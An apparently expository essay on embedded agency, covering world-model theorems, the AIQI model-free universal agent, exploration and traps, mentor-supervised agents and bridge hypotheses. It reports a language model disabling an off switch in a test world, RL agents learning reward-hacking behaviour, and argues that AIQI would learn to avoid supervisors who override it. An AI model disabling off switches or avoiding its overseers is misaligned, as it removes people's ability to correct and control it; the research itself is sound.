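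Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents.

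None of this applies to the small learners at the junction. They pursue one reward, and their six numbers would be useless for any other goal. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its action can act perfectly without a world model.

The theorem also guarantees less about self-changes than its title suggests, because it assumes that the action the policy selects is the action that takes place. If we describe D in terms of executed actions, Work always succeeds there, so the model the theorem guarantees would be perfectly accurate about D without representing the jam. Such a world model can be as Cartesian as AIXI's.

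The theorem doesn't apply to irreversible changes. Its proof requires a *communicating* environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent that has been destroyed can't return to an earlier state. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death may have forced animals to succeed without practice, and so to acquire world models. That is plausible, but their theorem doesn't cover environments in which the agent can die.

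The agent's model can also miss rare dangers. If an action damages the robot once in a thousand tries, then with 101 sub-goals the model's estimate of that probability can be off by as much as 0.0045, more than four times its true value. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not learn such unlikely events. They also say the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

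*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to worlds they can only partly observe. The result requires a randomizing agent to achieve more than half the best possible success rate, since otherwise it could answer every question by tossing a coin and reveal nothing.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the real states of the world and an agent can achieve one without noticing. Since delay carries no penalty, the agent can make its first move and then act at random until the required events have happened. Cifuentes warns that adding such a penalty might make the result false. The environment must still be communicating, so proving what a general agent has learned requires the same repetition that Demski's model-free learners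 needed in order to learn.

### Language models and the whisky

In 2026, two groups tested language models on text versions of the whisky world. Neither group updated the models' weights from experience in that world, so the results depend on how the models' earlier training generalizes and on what they can infer from the text in their context.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in a world containing whisky. Gallego told them that the whisky was worth 5 points, but not that it makes nine tenths of later steps random, and they had to plan their whole route in advance. When told only to reach the target efficiently, both models went through the whisky and each averaged 1 point, while the route around it scores 44. Telling them to reason step by step made no difference.

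In another condition, the model tried three episodes, looked at its plans and rewards, and rewrote its own instructions before trying again. Claude's average rose from 1 to 44 after a single rewrite, and Gemini also ended at about 44. In a further condition, the model also received a warning whenever it had done something dangerous. Gallego ran each condition with three random seeds, and also tested Claude in the off-switch world:

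| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | yes | yes |
| Rewrites instructions using rewards | yes | no |
| Rewrites instructions using rewards and warnings | no | no |

With fixed instructions, Claude got both worlds wrong, which none of Langlois and Everitt's four learners did. No update rule was operating in either world, so this combination of errors must come from Claude's earlier training and the wording of the task. When Claude rewrote its instructions using rewards alone, it behaved like the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt's theory would suggest this, because the total reward of whole episodes guides the change in both cases. An evolution strategy needs many trials, but Claude needed only three episodes, presumably because it already knew enough to propose a sensible alternative. Gallego leaves open how much of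 the result is due to such knowledge.

Claude behaved as its designers would want in both worlds only when it received warnings. The warnings had to come from somebody who already knew that the button and the whisky were dangerous, just as somebody had to decide which actions the simpler learners should record.

Gallego found the same pattern in a programming task where a plugin immediately gives 5 points but then corrupts 90 percent of the model's later actions. Both models used it and averaged −3. After reflecting on their rewards, they avoided it and scored 43.

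Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave their models less information. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's symbol, the four possible moves and the last four steps, but no goal or rewards. They ran each model for a total of 100 episodes across five random seeds.

| Model | Average score in the whisky world |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.81 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 44.17 |
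| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.06 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.87 |

They describe this world as nearly solved and put the maximum score at about 45. But GPT-5-mini's average is too high for an agent that always avoids the whisky. If their grid is the same as Gallego's, the best route around the whisky takes six steps and scores 50 − 6 = 44. An agent that drinks the whisky and walks straight on to the gold scores 50 + 5 − 4 = 51. GPT-5-mini's scores also varied within each seed by about as much as a mixture of 44s and 51s would, so it probably drank the whisky in about half of its episodes. It also seems to have walked straight afterwards, so the whisky may not have randomized its steps in this version. If so, the scores are not evidence that these models can cope with a change to themselves.

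Çağatan and Zhao did train smaller models by reinforcement learning, updating their weights, but in four other worlds. In one of these, the agent has to reach a goal on an island, each step costs 1 point, and entering the water ends the episode. Most of the models mistook the water for the goal, and training strengthened the mistake because an agent that drowns quickly loses fewer points than one that wanders. An AIXI that expects only negative rewards seeks its own death for the same reason. These models could learn from experience to drown quickly because the simulator started a new episode after every drowning. The largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, learned to reach the goal in one run but not in others.

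## A universal agent that predicts its own returns

The model-free learners at the junction can solve only small problems, while earlier agents that can learn in any computable environment all predict percepts. AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, is both universal and model-free, so it is the closest available test of whether the learning rule or the prior decides how an agent treats changes to itself. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee introduced it in *A Model-Free Universal AI* and proved that it eventually acts almost optimally in environments that need not restart, repeat or reveal their full state. Whether any model-free agent could do this had been an open problem.

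Like AIXI, AIQI has a hypothesis class and prior weights that it updates by Bayes's rule, but each of its hypotheses predicts only the return that will follow an action. Demski had asked whether learning to act requires a separate part that learns to predict. AIQI has such a part, although it predicts only returns.

### A return with finitely many values

AIQI's rewards lie between 0 and 1. It multiplies the discounted return by 1 − γ so that the return does too:

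R = (1 − γ) × (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

No agent can wait for an infinite sum, so AIQI stops adding after H steps. This leaves out at most γᴴ, which for γ = 0.9 and H = 66 is less than 0.001. AIQI then rounds the sum down to a multiple of 1/M, so only M values are possible and the rounding error is less than 1/M. Kim and Lee call the rounded sum the discretized return, zₜ. Ordinary discounting doesn't strictly require the rounding, but some other ways of discounting allow infinitely many different returns.

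Suppose the robot makes one trip after another through the junction, and H is 2, so that a return covers one trip. Dividing the rewards by 10 makes them fit the scale. Detour followed by Work then returns 0.09. Shortcut returns 0.11 if the arm works and 0.02 if it jams. These are the earlier values of 9, 11 and 2, divided by 100.

With M = 100, the rounding changes nothing. With M = 10, 0.09 and 0.02 become 0, while 0.11 becomes 0.1. The robot would then value Detour at 0 and Shortcut at 0.01, so it would take Shortcut even though it predicted every rounded return correctly.

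### Returns that arrive late

A percept arrives as soon as the agent has acted, but a return is complete only after H rewards. Suppose H is 3 and the agent is about to act at step 8. The return for step 7 depends on the rewards at steps 7, 8 and 9, so the agent doesn't have it yet. The latest complete return is the one for step 5. AIQI therefore can't record each return next to its action and predict the next return in the sequence.

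Kim and Lee instead insert a return only at every Nth step, counting back from the present, where N is at least H. With N = 3, the sequence at step 8 is

a₁e₁ a₂**z₂**e₂ a₃e₃ a₄e₄ a₅**z₅**e₅ a₆e₆ a₇e₇ a₈

and the next symbol to predict is z₈. At step 9, AIQI uses a different copy of its history, with returns inserted at steps 3 and 6. At step 10, the returns are at steps 1, 4 and 7. So AIQI has N predictors that take turns. All of them see every action and percept, but each learns from only one return in N.

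### The mixture and the choice of action

A *return-predictor* takes a history with inserted returns, followed by an action, and gives a probability to each possible value of the next return. Each of AIQI's N predictors is a weighted average of many return-predictors φ:

ψ(z | h, a) = Σ ω(φ | h) × φ(z | h, a)

When a return is complete, AIQI updates the weights of its return-predictors by Bayes's rule. The predictors use actions and percepts only as inputs, so a predictor can gain weight by predicting returns accurately, even if it explains nothing the agent observes.

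AIQI's value for an action is the average return that ψ predicts:

Q(h, a) = Σ z × ψ(z | h, a)

AIQI takes the action with the highest value, except that with probability τ it picks uniformly at random from all the actions. With two actions and τ = 0.01, each action always has at least a 0.5 percent chance of being picked.

AIQI needs this exploration because it observes returns only for the actions it takes. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that plan with a learned model. The model can predict its training data perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong about actions that never appear in the data, and a planner tends to choose actions whose value its model overestimates.

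Many learners explore less over time, but AIQI's exploration rate stays constant. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, explain why a shrinking rate can fail when some opportunities become rarer. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will, on average, explore only once ever while the door is open. With a constant rate, the expected number of times it explores while the door is open grows without limit.

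### What the theorem requires and guarantees

The theorem needs a grain of truth, meaning that for each of the N predictors, the class must contain the return-predictor that gives the true probabilities of AIQI's returns when AIQI itself chooses the actions. AIQI's choices depend on its predictors, so this is the grain of truth problem again, which Kim and Lee solve with reflective oracles.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced the standard of success. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the agent's policy goes to zero. AIQI meets a slightly looser standard, under which the gap eventually stays within a tolerance ε that the designer chooses.

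Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no agent that chooses deterministically can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In one environment, Up always gives a reward of 1/2 and Down gives 0, so a successful agent must eventually stop choosing Down many times in a row. But in another environment, a long enough run of Downs unlocks a reward of 1 for every later Down, and the agent never finds this out. With γ = 0.9, three Downs in a row are enough for the construction. An agent that explores at a constant rate will eventually choose Down three times in a row by chance.

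For a tolerance ε, the theorem requires

- τ of at most ε(1 − γ)/10
- M of at least 10/(ε(1 − γ))
- a horizon H long enough that the rewards it leaves out come to at most ε(1 − γ)/10
- N of at least H plus the number of steps it takes discounting to shrink a reward to ε/5 of its size.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, AIQI may explore on at most one step in 1,000. It needs at least 1,000 possible returns, a horizon of 66 steps and 104 predictors.

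The proof has four steps:

1. The predicted return probabilities converge to the true ones. This follows from the grain of truth and a classical theorem by Blackwell and Dubins. Since every action always has some chance, the predictions also become accurate for courses of action that AIQI rarely takes.
2. Accurate return probabilities give accurate values, apart from the errors due to rounding and the finite horizon.
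3. With accurate values, AIQI's choices are nearly the best available at each step, given how it will behave afterwards. Random exploration costs it a little.
4. If its choices are nearly the best in this sense in every situation that matters, its whole policy is nearly optimal.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Suppose an agent at the original junction always idled in room C. Detour would then be worth 0 to it, so Shortcut would be its best choice given its later behaviour, although the policy as a whole would be poor. But idling is not the best choice in C. Once the agent works there, Detour is worth 9 and Shortcut is no longer the best choice.

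The gap between a policy and the best one is at most the loss from the present choice plus γ times the expected gap one step later. Kim and Lee apply this inequality repeatedly along the path where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. The agent may almost never follow that path, so the first step has to cover rarely taken actions too. The N − H extra steps between inserted returns let Kim and Lee extend the argument far enough along the path.

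The theorem doesn't bound how long AIQI takes to learn. With two actions and the settings above, the proof's guarantee applies only once the predicted probabilities are within about 10⁻¹²⁹ of the true ones, because a particular run of 39 exploratory actions is so improbable. AIQI may well do better than this in practice.

Kim and Lee use the same technique to repair the convergence result for Self-AIXI. If Self-AIXI also explores at a constant rate, it becomes nearly optimal without the "sensible off-policy" assumption that Wyeth criticized. Even if it doubted that it would choose Work in room C, it would sometimes enter C, choose Work and revise its beliefs about itself. Wyeth's swimmer would eventually jump into the water and learn that it can swim, but the same exploration would also lead an agent that can't swim to jump in.

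### Experiments in three small games

Kim and Lee also built a version that a computer can run. It predicts with context tree weighting, a fast method that combines predictions based on shorter and longer stretches of recent history. They compared it with an established approximation of AIXI that uses the same method to predict percepts and then searches through possible futures. They tested both on rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it, a poker game with three cards, and a four-by-four grid with a goal.

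For the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward in all three games. It makes each decision quickly because it doesn't search, and its runs lasted 100,000 steps, against 10,000 for the approximation of AIXI. The result is evidence that acting without planning takes little computing time, but not that AIQI learns more from each step. With far more computing time, the approximation of AIXI can play optimally.

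The theorem doesn't cover these settings. They leave no extra steps between inserted returns, and in two of the games M is 9, but the theorem always requires it to be more than 10. Nothing in the games can override the player's moves or damage the player, so the experiments don't test how AIQI handles changes to itself.

### The agent inside its own hypotheses

One of AIXI's hypotheses might be that Work in room C yields 10. This is true whether or not AIXI ever works there, because the hypothesis takes actions as given. AIQI's hypotheses instead predict returns, which depend on what the agent does later. The return after Detour is 9 if AIQI then chooses Work in C and 0 if it idles there, so the correct prediction for Detour depends on which of these AIQI will do.

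Kim and Lee remark that AIQI, unlike AIXI, has to deal with self-reference, and that this connects it to embedded agency. Their definitions support a stronger conclusion, which they don't draw, that AIQI still has a prior even though it has no model of the world. The prior is over return-predictors instead of worlds, and its class must include predictors that account for the agent's effect on its own returns.

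AIQI's hypotheses arguably still include a model of the world. With a reflective oracle, the obvious way to construct the correct return-predictor is to simulate the environment with AIQI acting in it and add up the rewards. AIQI uses only the outputs of its return-predictors, so it treats such a simulation the same as a list of scores that happens to be right.

The prior weights matter less for AIQI than for AIXI. The theorem requires only that the correct return-predictors have some positive weight. Enough weight on the hypothesis that Shortcut ends all reward can keep AIXI from ever taking Shortcut. AIQI would eventually take Shortcut by chance, and the first return of 2 would refute the hypothesis. A bad prior can delay AIQI for a very long time, but exploration eventually produces the evidence against that prior if the agent survives.

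### Learning from another policy's actions

When another policy has produced the history, AIXI still learns to act optimally if any agent could learn to do so from such histories. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to come even close to optimal in the same situation.

Kim's slides for a talk on *A Model-Free Universal AI* illustrate the idea with a game of two moves, each 0 or 1. Opening with 1 gives a reward of 0.1 whatever the second move is. Opening with 0 gives a reward of 1 if the second move is 1, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the policy that produced the history plays 1 only 5 percent of the time after opening with 0, in line with the proportions in the proof. AIQI learns that opening with 0 returns 0.05 on average and opening with 1 returns 0.1, so it opens with 1. AIXI learns the rules from the same history, so it opens with 0, follows with 1 and gets a reward of 1.

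The junction has the same structure, although Kim and Lee don't discuss overrides. Shortcut would be the better opening if Work reliably followed it, but Idle usually follows in room D. AIQI bases its value for Shortcut on the returns that actually followed it. With τ = 0.01, it values Shortcut at about 2.90 and Detour at about 8.96, so it takes Detour except when exploring. AIQI gets the two-move game wrong and the junction right because it expects later actions to continue as they have in the record. AIXI expects to choose every later action itself, so it gets the game right and the junction wrong.

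Neither agent can tell from the record alone which expectation is correct. In the game, the poor second moves stop when the new agent takes over, but in room D the jams continue.

AIQI values Shortcut at 2.9 whether its record holds intended or executed actions, because the return that follows Shortcut is the same either way. The values that Q-learning and AIXI give Shortcut depend on which actions are recorded. For AIQI, the record still matters when the robot chooses in a room. If the wires in C are crossed, AIQI needs a record of its intended actions to discover that selecting Idle makes the arm work. The optimality theorem also covers a world with overrides only if the record holds intended actions, since it assumes that AIQI's own policy generates the recorded actions. If a supervisor rather than a fault holds the robot back in D, AIQI will learn to avoid the supervisor.

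### Optimal from wherever it ends up

AIQI's guarantee concerns the gap between the best achievable value and AIQI's own value, and both are measured from the history the agent has reached. Suppose a fall destroys the robot, and we represent this as a state where every reward is 0 forever. The best possible policy from there is worth 0. AIQI's policy is also worth 0, so the gap is zero and the guarantee holds perfectly. (AIQI's environments must always produce another percept, so missing probability can't represent death here. Kim lists environments without this restriction as future work.)

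When Lattimore and Hutter defined asymptotic optimality, they noted that an agent which deliberately walked into an inescapable hell would count as optimal from then on. Cohen and colleagues likewise write that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". Lattimore and Hutter thought the problem was probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

AIQI's constant exploration also makes such an end likely. Suppose the junction has a third action, Jump, that destroys the robot. With τ = 0.01, AIQI jumps with a probability of at least 1/300 on every trip, so its chance of surviving 1,000 trips is under 4 percent. This is true even if AIQI already predicts that Jump returns 0, because it explores without consulting its predictions. A smaller τ postpones the jump but doesn't prevent it. If a fatal course of action takes a fixed number of steps and the opportunity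 keeps coming back, AIQI will eventually take it with probability 1. AIQI could take longer than the age of the universe to complete a long and complicated course of action, but it doesn't take long to try a single action.

Kim and Lee don't discuss fatal actions, but Cohen and colleagues had already proved something similar about every strongly asymptotically optimal agent. They suppose that such an agent is often in a certain kind of situation but tries some course of action there only finitely many times. There is a computable environment that matches the true one so far but gives the maximum reward forever once the agent tries that course of action again. The agent can't exclude this environment, and it must eventually do well in every computable environment, so it has to keep trying everything. If one of the things it keeps trying has some fixed chance of destroying it, it will be destroyed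 with probability 1 unless it first becomes unable to reach its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

Their theorem assumes that the agent isn't already going to receive nearly maximal rewards forever, because such an agent would have nothing to gain by trying something else. The theorem doesn't apply directly to AIQI, which is optimal only to within ε. But AIQI reaches the same outcome more directly, and without the assumption about rewards, because its random choices already include every action.

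AIXI, by contrast, can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. A Bayesian agent starts with even odds that this step will never come. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying. Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable behaviour for an agent that might otherwise come to harm. AIQI would keep trying the second action forever, so it would discover the reward if the step came, but it would also try the action if it were deadly.

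A stricter standard, *regret*, would count what the agent lost by falling into the trap. Regret is the difference between the reward the best policy would have collected from the beginning and the reward the agent has collected. As *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) explains, no agent can keep its regret low in every environment. If one of two identical doors leads to a trap, there is always a version of the world in which the agent picks the wrong door. Theorists therefore assume recoverability when they prove low regret, meaning that an agent can regain most of the value by switching to the best policy at any time. This assumption fails if the environment can destroy the agent.

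### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Kim and Lee suggest that better exploration strategies, such as those of knowledge-seeking agents, could improve AIQI. Kim's slides also mention Thompson sampling. A more selective strategy might well learn faster. *Inq*, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores more when it expects to learn more, so it explores less as it has less left to learn. But Cohen and colleagues show that both knowledge-seeking agents like Inq and agents that use Thompson sampling still try everything, and so end up destroyed or incapacitated.

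Their alternative is an agent, *Mentee*, that explores only by letting a trusted mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. It gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy, because it may never try something the mentor avoids. In a simple test world with traps, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

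*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops this approach for a pessimistic version of AIXI. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large loss, −L. After long experience of good rewards, the agent expects that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a lot. Whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, with a probability that falls from 10 percent at step 1,000 to 1 percent at step 1,000,000.

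Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or outdoes its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own choices will never be the first to cause an event that a short enough program can recognize. Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the L required. The restriction applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors could not. The agent might also build a successor without the same restriction. The method is not computable, and it is only as safe as the mentors.

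AIQI could not simply adopt this scheme, because its proof requires every action to keep some minimum probability, and a good mentor gives fatal actions zero probability. A mentor who takes control is also an override. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent plans as if it will never have to yield, as AIXI does in room D, so it has no direct reason to avoid its mentors. AIQI's returns, however, would include whatever happened after a mentor stepped in, so if mentors earned less reward than AIQI could have earned alone, it would learn to avoid situations in which they take over.

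## Which problems of naturalized induction an update rule can answer

Sarsa with executed actions takes Detour without any hypotheses about arms, wires or processors. AIQI also takes it, with hypotheses only about returns. If learners like these already treat self-changes correctly, it isn't obvious what naturalized induction would add. The strongest case that it would add nothing has four steps:

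1. Only agents that hold explicit hypotheses about the world need naturalized induction.
2. Model-free learners hold no such hypotheses.
3. Their update target can take self-changes into account.
4. So model-free learners do not face the problem.

If this is right, an open theoretical problem comes down to one term in a learning rule.

### Who needs naturalized induction

Soares writes down exactly the ordinary problem that Solomonoff induction solves, and hypotheses do not appear in it. A predictor A is any function that takes the bits observed so far and returns a probability Aₜ that the next bit will be 1. If environment M then produces the bit Mₜ, the predictor's score in M is

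S(A, M) = Σ(t) [Mₜ × log Aₜ + (1 − Mₜ) × log(1 − Aₜ)]

Suppose the bits are 1, 1 and 0, and the predictor gave 1 a probability of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Its score is log 0.8 + log 0.8 + log 0.7, or about −0.80. A perfect predictor would score 0. The overall score is the sum of S(A, M) over every program M, weighted by Solomonoff's prior.

Solomonoff induction does well by this measure and uses hypotheses, but a neural network or a lookup table that returned the same probabilities would get the same score. Hypotheses are one way of doing the task, so it is a mistake to claim that only agents with hypotheses need naturalized induction.

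Q-learning doesn't predict bits, so it has no score on the prediction task, but it does have one on the second task Soares describes, in which the agent chooses actions and its score is the reward it collects. Any rule for choosing actions has such a score. Soares wants a naturalized version of this task too, in which an agent learns to achieve goals in a universe that contains it, and a robot faces that task whatever it stores in its memory.

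The sum in Soares's formula ends at the last bit the environment produces, so a predictor gets the same score whether or not it foresaw the end of its data. Even a perfect score would therefore be no evidence that a predictor can anticipate its own destruction, as the anvil problem requires.

A better reason to do without hypotheses comes from Demski's objection, in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, to agents that have one part for forming accurate beliefs and another for getting reward. Such an agent has limited computing power and should use it to predict what matters, so practical concerns ought to influence its beliefs. But if the reward-seeking part can adjust the beliefs, it can also corrupt them, so the designer has to protect them from the rest of the agent. An agent that could rebuild itself to get more reward might remove that protection. A single process that learned to act directly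 would have no separate belief-forming part to protect.

Demski suspects that the gradient gap makes this impossible for an agent learning within its own lifetime, though he presents the whole argument as speculative. It is reasonable to want this for an embedded agent, since a protected layer of beliefs is one more thing the world can damage. Achieving it would change how the agent works but not its task.

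### Learners without hypotheses

Richens and colleagues trace the idea that an agent needs no model back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at the world whenever it needs to has less use for a copy of it.

This describes the table-based learners at the junction well, but it is doubtful for more capable ones. AIQI has a prior over predictors of its own returns, and Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent good at enough goals encodes the probabilities of its actions' results. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or fetch an engineer. Suppose the repair takes five steps and the robot has an 80 percent chance of finding an engineer. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, the whole repair has a 77 percent chance, so the robot should fetch the engineer.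 If each step has a 96 percent chance, the repair has an 82 percent chance, so the robot should attempt it. A robot that reliably makes this choice well has information about the reliability of its own arm, even if nobody can find where that information is stored. Cifuentes derives a world model from goals made of only two different sub-goals, so the conclusion also applies to less general agents.

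The argument therefore has to rely either on learners that clearly hold no hypotheses, which are too limited to be a general solution, or on learners that might be general enough but probably hold something close to hypotheses. A designer also can't count on these implicit models to include every change to the agent. Richens and colleagues assume that the probabilities never change, which is false of a robot whose arm is wearing out.

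### What "hidden" and "solved" can mean

An update target can take self-changes into account, as it does in the junction example. It doesn't follow that the learner represents those changes, because a learner can depend on a fact without representing it.

An assumption is hidden in a learner when the learner's reward depends on whether the assumption is true, but nothing the learner stores would be different if it were false. Lack of representation alone doesn't make an assumption hidden. For example, the Q-learning table contains nothing about the weather outside, but this isn't a hidden assumption about the weather, since the robot's reward doesn't depend on it.

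We can apply this definition to the junction by raising the probability of a jam in D from 0 to 0.9. Q-learning with executed actions learns the same six numbers as before, even though its average return falls from 11 to 2.9, so it has a hidden assumption that the arm works. Sarsa with executed actions does not have this assumption, because its entry for Shortcut falls from 11 to 2.9. But if one trip in ten destroys the robot and the rest go well, Sarsa's entry stays at 11, so it has a hidden assumption that every trip leaves a record.

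By this definition, AIXI's assumption that its best action will always take place is also hidden. It is visible in the planning formula, but nothing the agent experiences can count as evidence against it.

A practical test of an update rule is to let a learner settle and then introduce a kind of self-change it has never met. If the learner handles the new change badly until it has collected new data, the rule dealt with the old change but not the general problem. The failure is much worse if the change also stops the learner from learning. A robot whose camera develops a fault may adjust after a few hundred trips, but a robot whose learning rate drops to zero will never adjust, however much data it collects.

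The test is demanding, but Solomonoff induction passes the equivalent test for prediction, since nobody has to list in advance the computable patterns it may encounter. Soares wants an equally strong result for agents inside their worlds, and it is reasonable to reserve the word "solved" for such a result. Nothing discussed so far, including the Bayesian agents, qualifies. Meulemans and colleagues, whose theory is among the most developed, explicitly set aside the possibility that an agent or its environment could modify the agent's policy.

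An update rule *answers* a problem of naturalized induction if it produces the right behaviour from ordinary experience. It *moves* the problem if the right behaviour then depends on something the designer has to supply elsewhere. It leaves the problem *untouched* if changing the rule makes no difference.

| Problem | Verdict | What the behaviour still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-changes the agent meets often | answered | which actions the designer records |
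| Self-changes it meets once or never | moved | starting values, generalization, resets |
| Locating its own hardware and sensors | untouched | fixed wiring between sensors and memory |
| A world too large to model | partly answered | what the agent can observe |
| Goals about the world | untouched | how well the reward measures the goal |

### Frequent, rare and fatal changes

An agent that undergoes the same self-change repeatedly can learn its effects from the returns, but what it learns is reliable only if the change still occurs after training. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who stops a self-driving car from leaving the road during training but not afterwards. If the car's value estimates include the effects of the supervisor's corrections, it may learn that driving near the edge is safe.

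For rare changes, a commenter on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014) separates two problems. The first is how to plan when actions may modify the agent, which the commenter thinks is fairly tractable because a computable agent can represent itself as part of its environment. The second, harder problem is how to learn in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. The commenter doubts that this has any general solution, and expects every learner to need either supervision or a prior suited to its environment.

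This is largely right, so we can't always blame the Cartesian assumption when an agent walks into an unfamiliar trap. A person who has never seen or heard of electricity may touch a live wire. However, a learner doesn't always have to suffer an accident to learn about it. Suppose the robot at the junction watches ten others of the same make enter D, and nine come out with jammed arms. A person in its place would stay out. Sarsa can't use this evidence, because it updates an entry only when the robot itself takes that action. To use the evidence, the robot would have to recognize that it is the same sort of machine as the ones it is watching.

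### Bridge hypotheses

An agent's data and its picture of the physical world come in different forms. The data might be a sequence of colours, while the picture is about atoms. A *bridge hypothesis* connects the two by specifying which physical states go with which experiences.

Bensinger's example is an imaginary agent, Cai, that sees colours in groups of four. Its experiences so far are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, where each tile is black, white or gray and changes according to fixed laws. It takes the four colours to be readings of the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

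One possible bridge is that black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and gray ones magenta. On this reading, the southern tile has stayed black and the western one white. The northern tile turned black once, at the third step, and the eastern tile has alternated between gray and white. Cai then needs laws that would make the tiles behave this way, but it could also adopt simpler laws and a more complicated bridge. Bensinger gives a pair of hypotheses that differ in this way, fit all of Cai's experiences equally well and predict different colours next.

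Which one Cai believes therefore depends on how its prior treats bridges. Suppose one hypothesis needs 30 bits for its laws and 5 for its bridge, while the other needs 20 and 15. If the prior counts all the bits, the two start with equal weight. If it counts only the laws, the second starts with 1,024 times the weight of the first. If the prior didn't penalize complex bridges at all, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complicated experience. If the prior penalized them too heavily, Cai would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own experiences.

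Cai can also form bridge hypotheses about its own body. If it works out that its only sensor is on its left side and that its movements come from its right, it can infer that damage to the left side would leave it acting on worse information. It then has a reason to protect that side before anything has damaged it. It can also consider hypotheses in which its experiences stop. An agent needs these inferences to deal with a change to itself that it has never undergone.

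A table of action values has a kind of fixed bridge, in that each row belongs to a sensor reading. Suppose room C is lit green and room D red, the wires in C are crossed, and the robot uses Q-learning with intended actions. It learns to select Idle under green light and Work under red. If someone then puts a filter on its camera that swaps the two colours, the robot will take Detour, see red, select Work and idle, so it gets 0 instead of 9. It has to relearn every row by trial and error. An agent with a bridge hypothesis about its camera could notice the filter and reinterpret all its readings at once. Switching from Q-learning to Sarsa would not give the robot this ability.

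It is less certain that bridge hypotheses are the right remedy. *Embedded Agency* says naturalized induction is difficult because of this mismatch between mental and physical terms, but questions a design that combines self-knowledge, theories of the universe and a bridge between them. Babies do not seem to learn that way, and each theory describes the universe as if from outside it. The agent must also still mark off some of what happens in the world as its own experience. The same commenter on *Bridge Collapse* thinks the distinction matters less than it seems, since people start out as intuitive dualists and can learn better. This suggests that a learner can overcome dualism, provided its design lets evidence against dualism change its beliefs.

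### A world larger than the agent

Model-free learning helps most when the world is too large to model. Soares showed that a size-limited version of Solomonoff induction gives probability zero to any world that contains it. Q-learning can't make this mistake, because it doesn't assign probabilities to worlds. *Embedded Agency* adds that when a Bayesian learner's hypothesis class leaves out the truth, its beliefs may oscillate forever and its probabilities may not match how often events happen. Even an agent that knew the exact laws of its universe might be unable to calculate what they imply. A model-free learner doesn't have to calculate the consequences of an action, because it learns from them after they happen.

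It does have to keep learning. Suppose that after a thousand trips by Detour, the fault moves from D to C for reasons the robot can't observe. Detour is now worth 0.9 and Shortcut 11, but Sarsa with executed actions still has them at 9 and 2.9. With a learning rate of 1/n, the old returns weigh so heavily that it takes about 3,050 further trips for Detour's entry to fall below Shortcut's. With a fixed rate of 0.1 it takes about 14. The fixed rate gives up exact convergence in a world that stays the same in order to keep up with one that doesn't. (A one-step planner that knew that exactly one room is faulty, and that the fault can move, would need a single jam in C.)

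In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to prove that an embedded agent should never stop adapting. They place the agent inside a world like Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so a patch of cells can be an agent, and the world is always larger than that patch.

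One way to score such an agent is by its *interactivity*, which is roughly how complex its future behaviour is, as long as its past experience makes that behaviour predictable. By this measure, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This result depends heavily on the measure, which gives higher scores to agents that keep finding new things to learn, so it doesn't imply that a robot that only has to sort boxes must keep adapting. In experiments with a model-based learner, ordinary deep networks sustained interactivity poorly, while networks made only of linear layers did better as they got larger.

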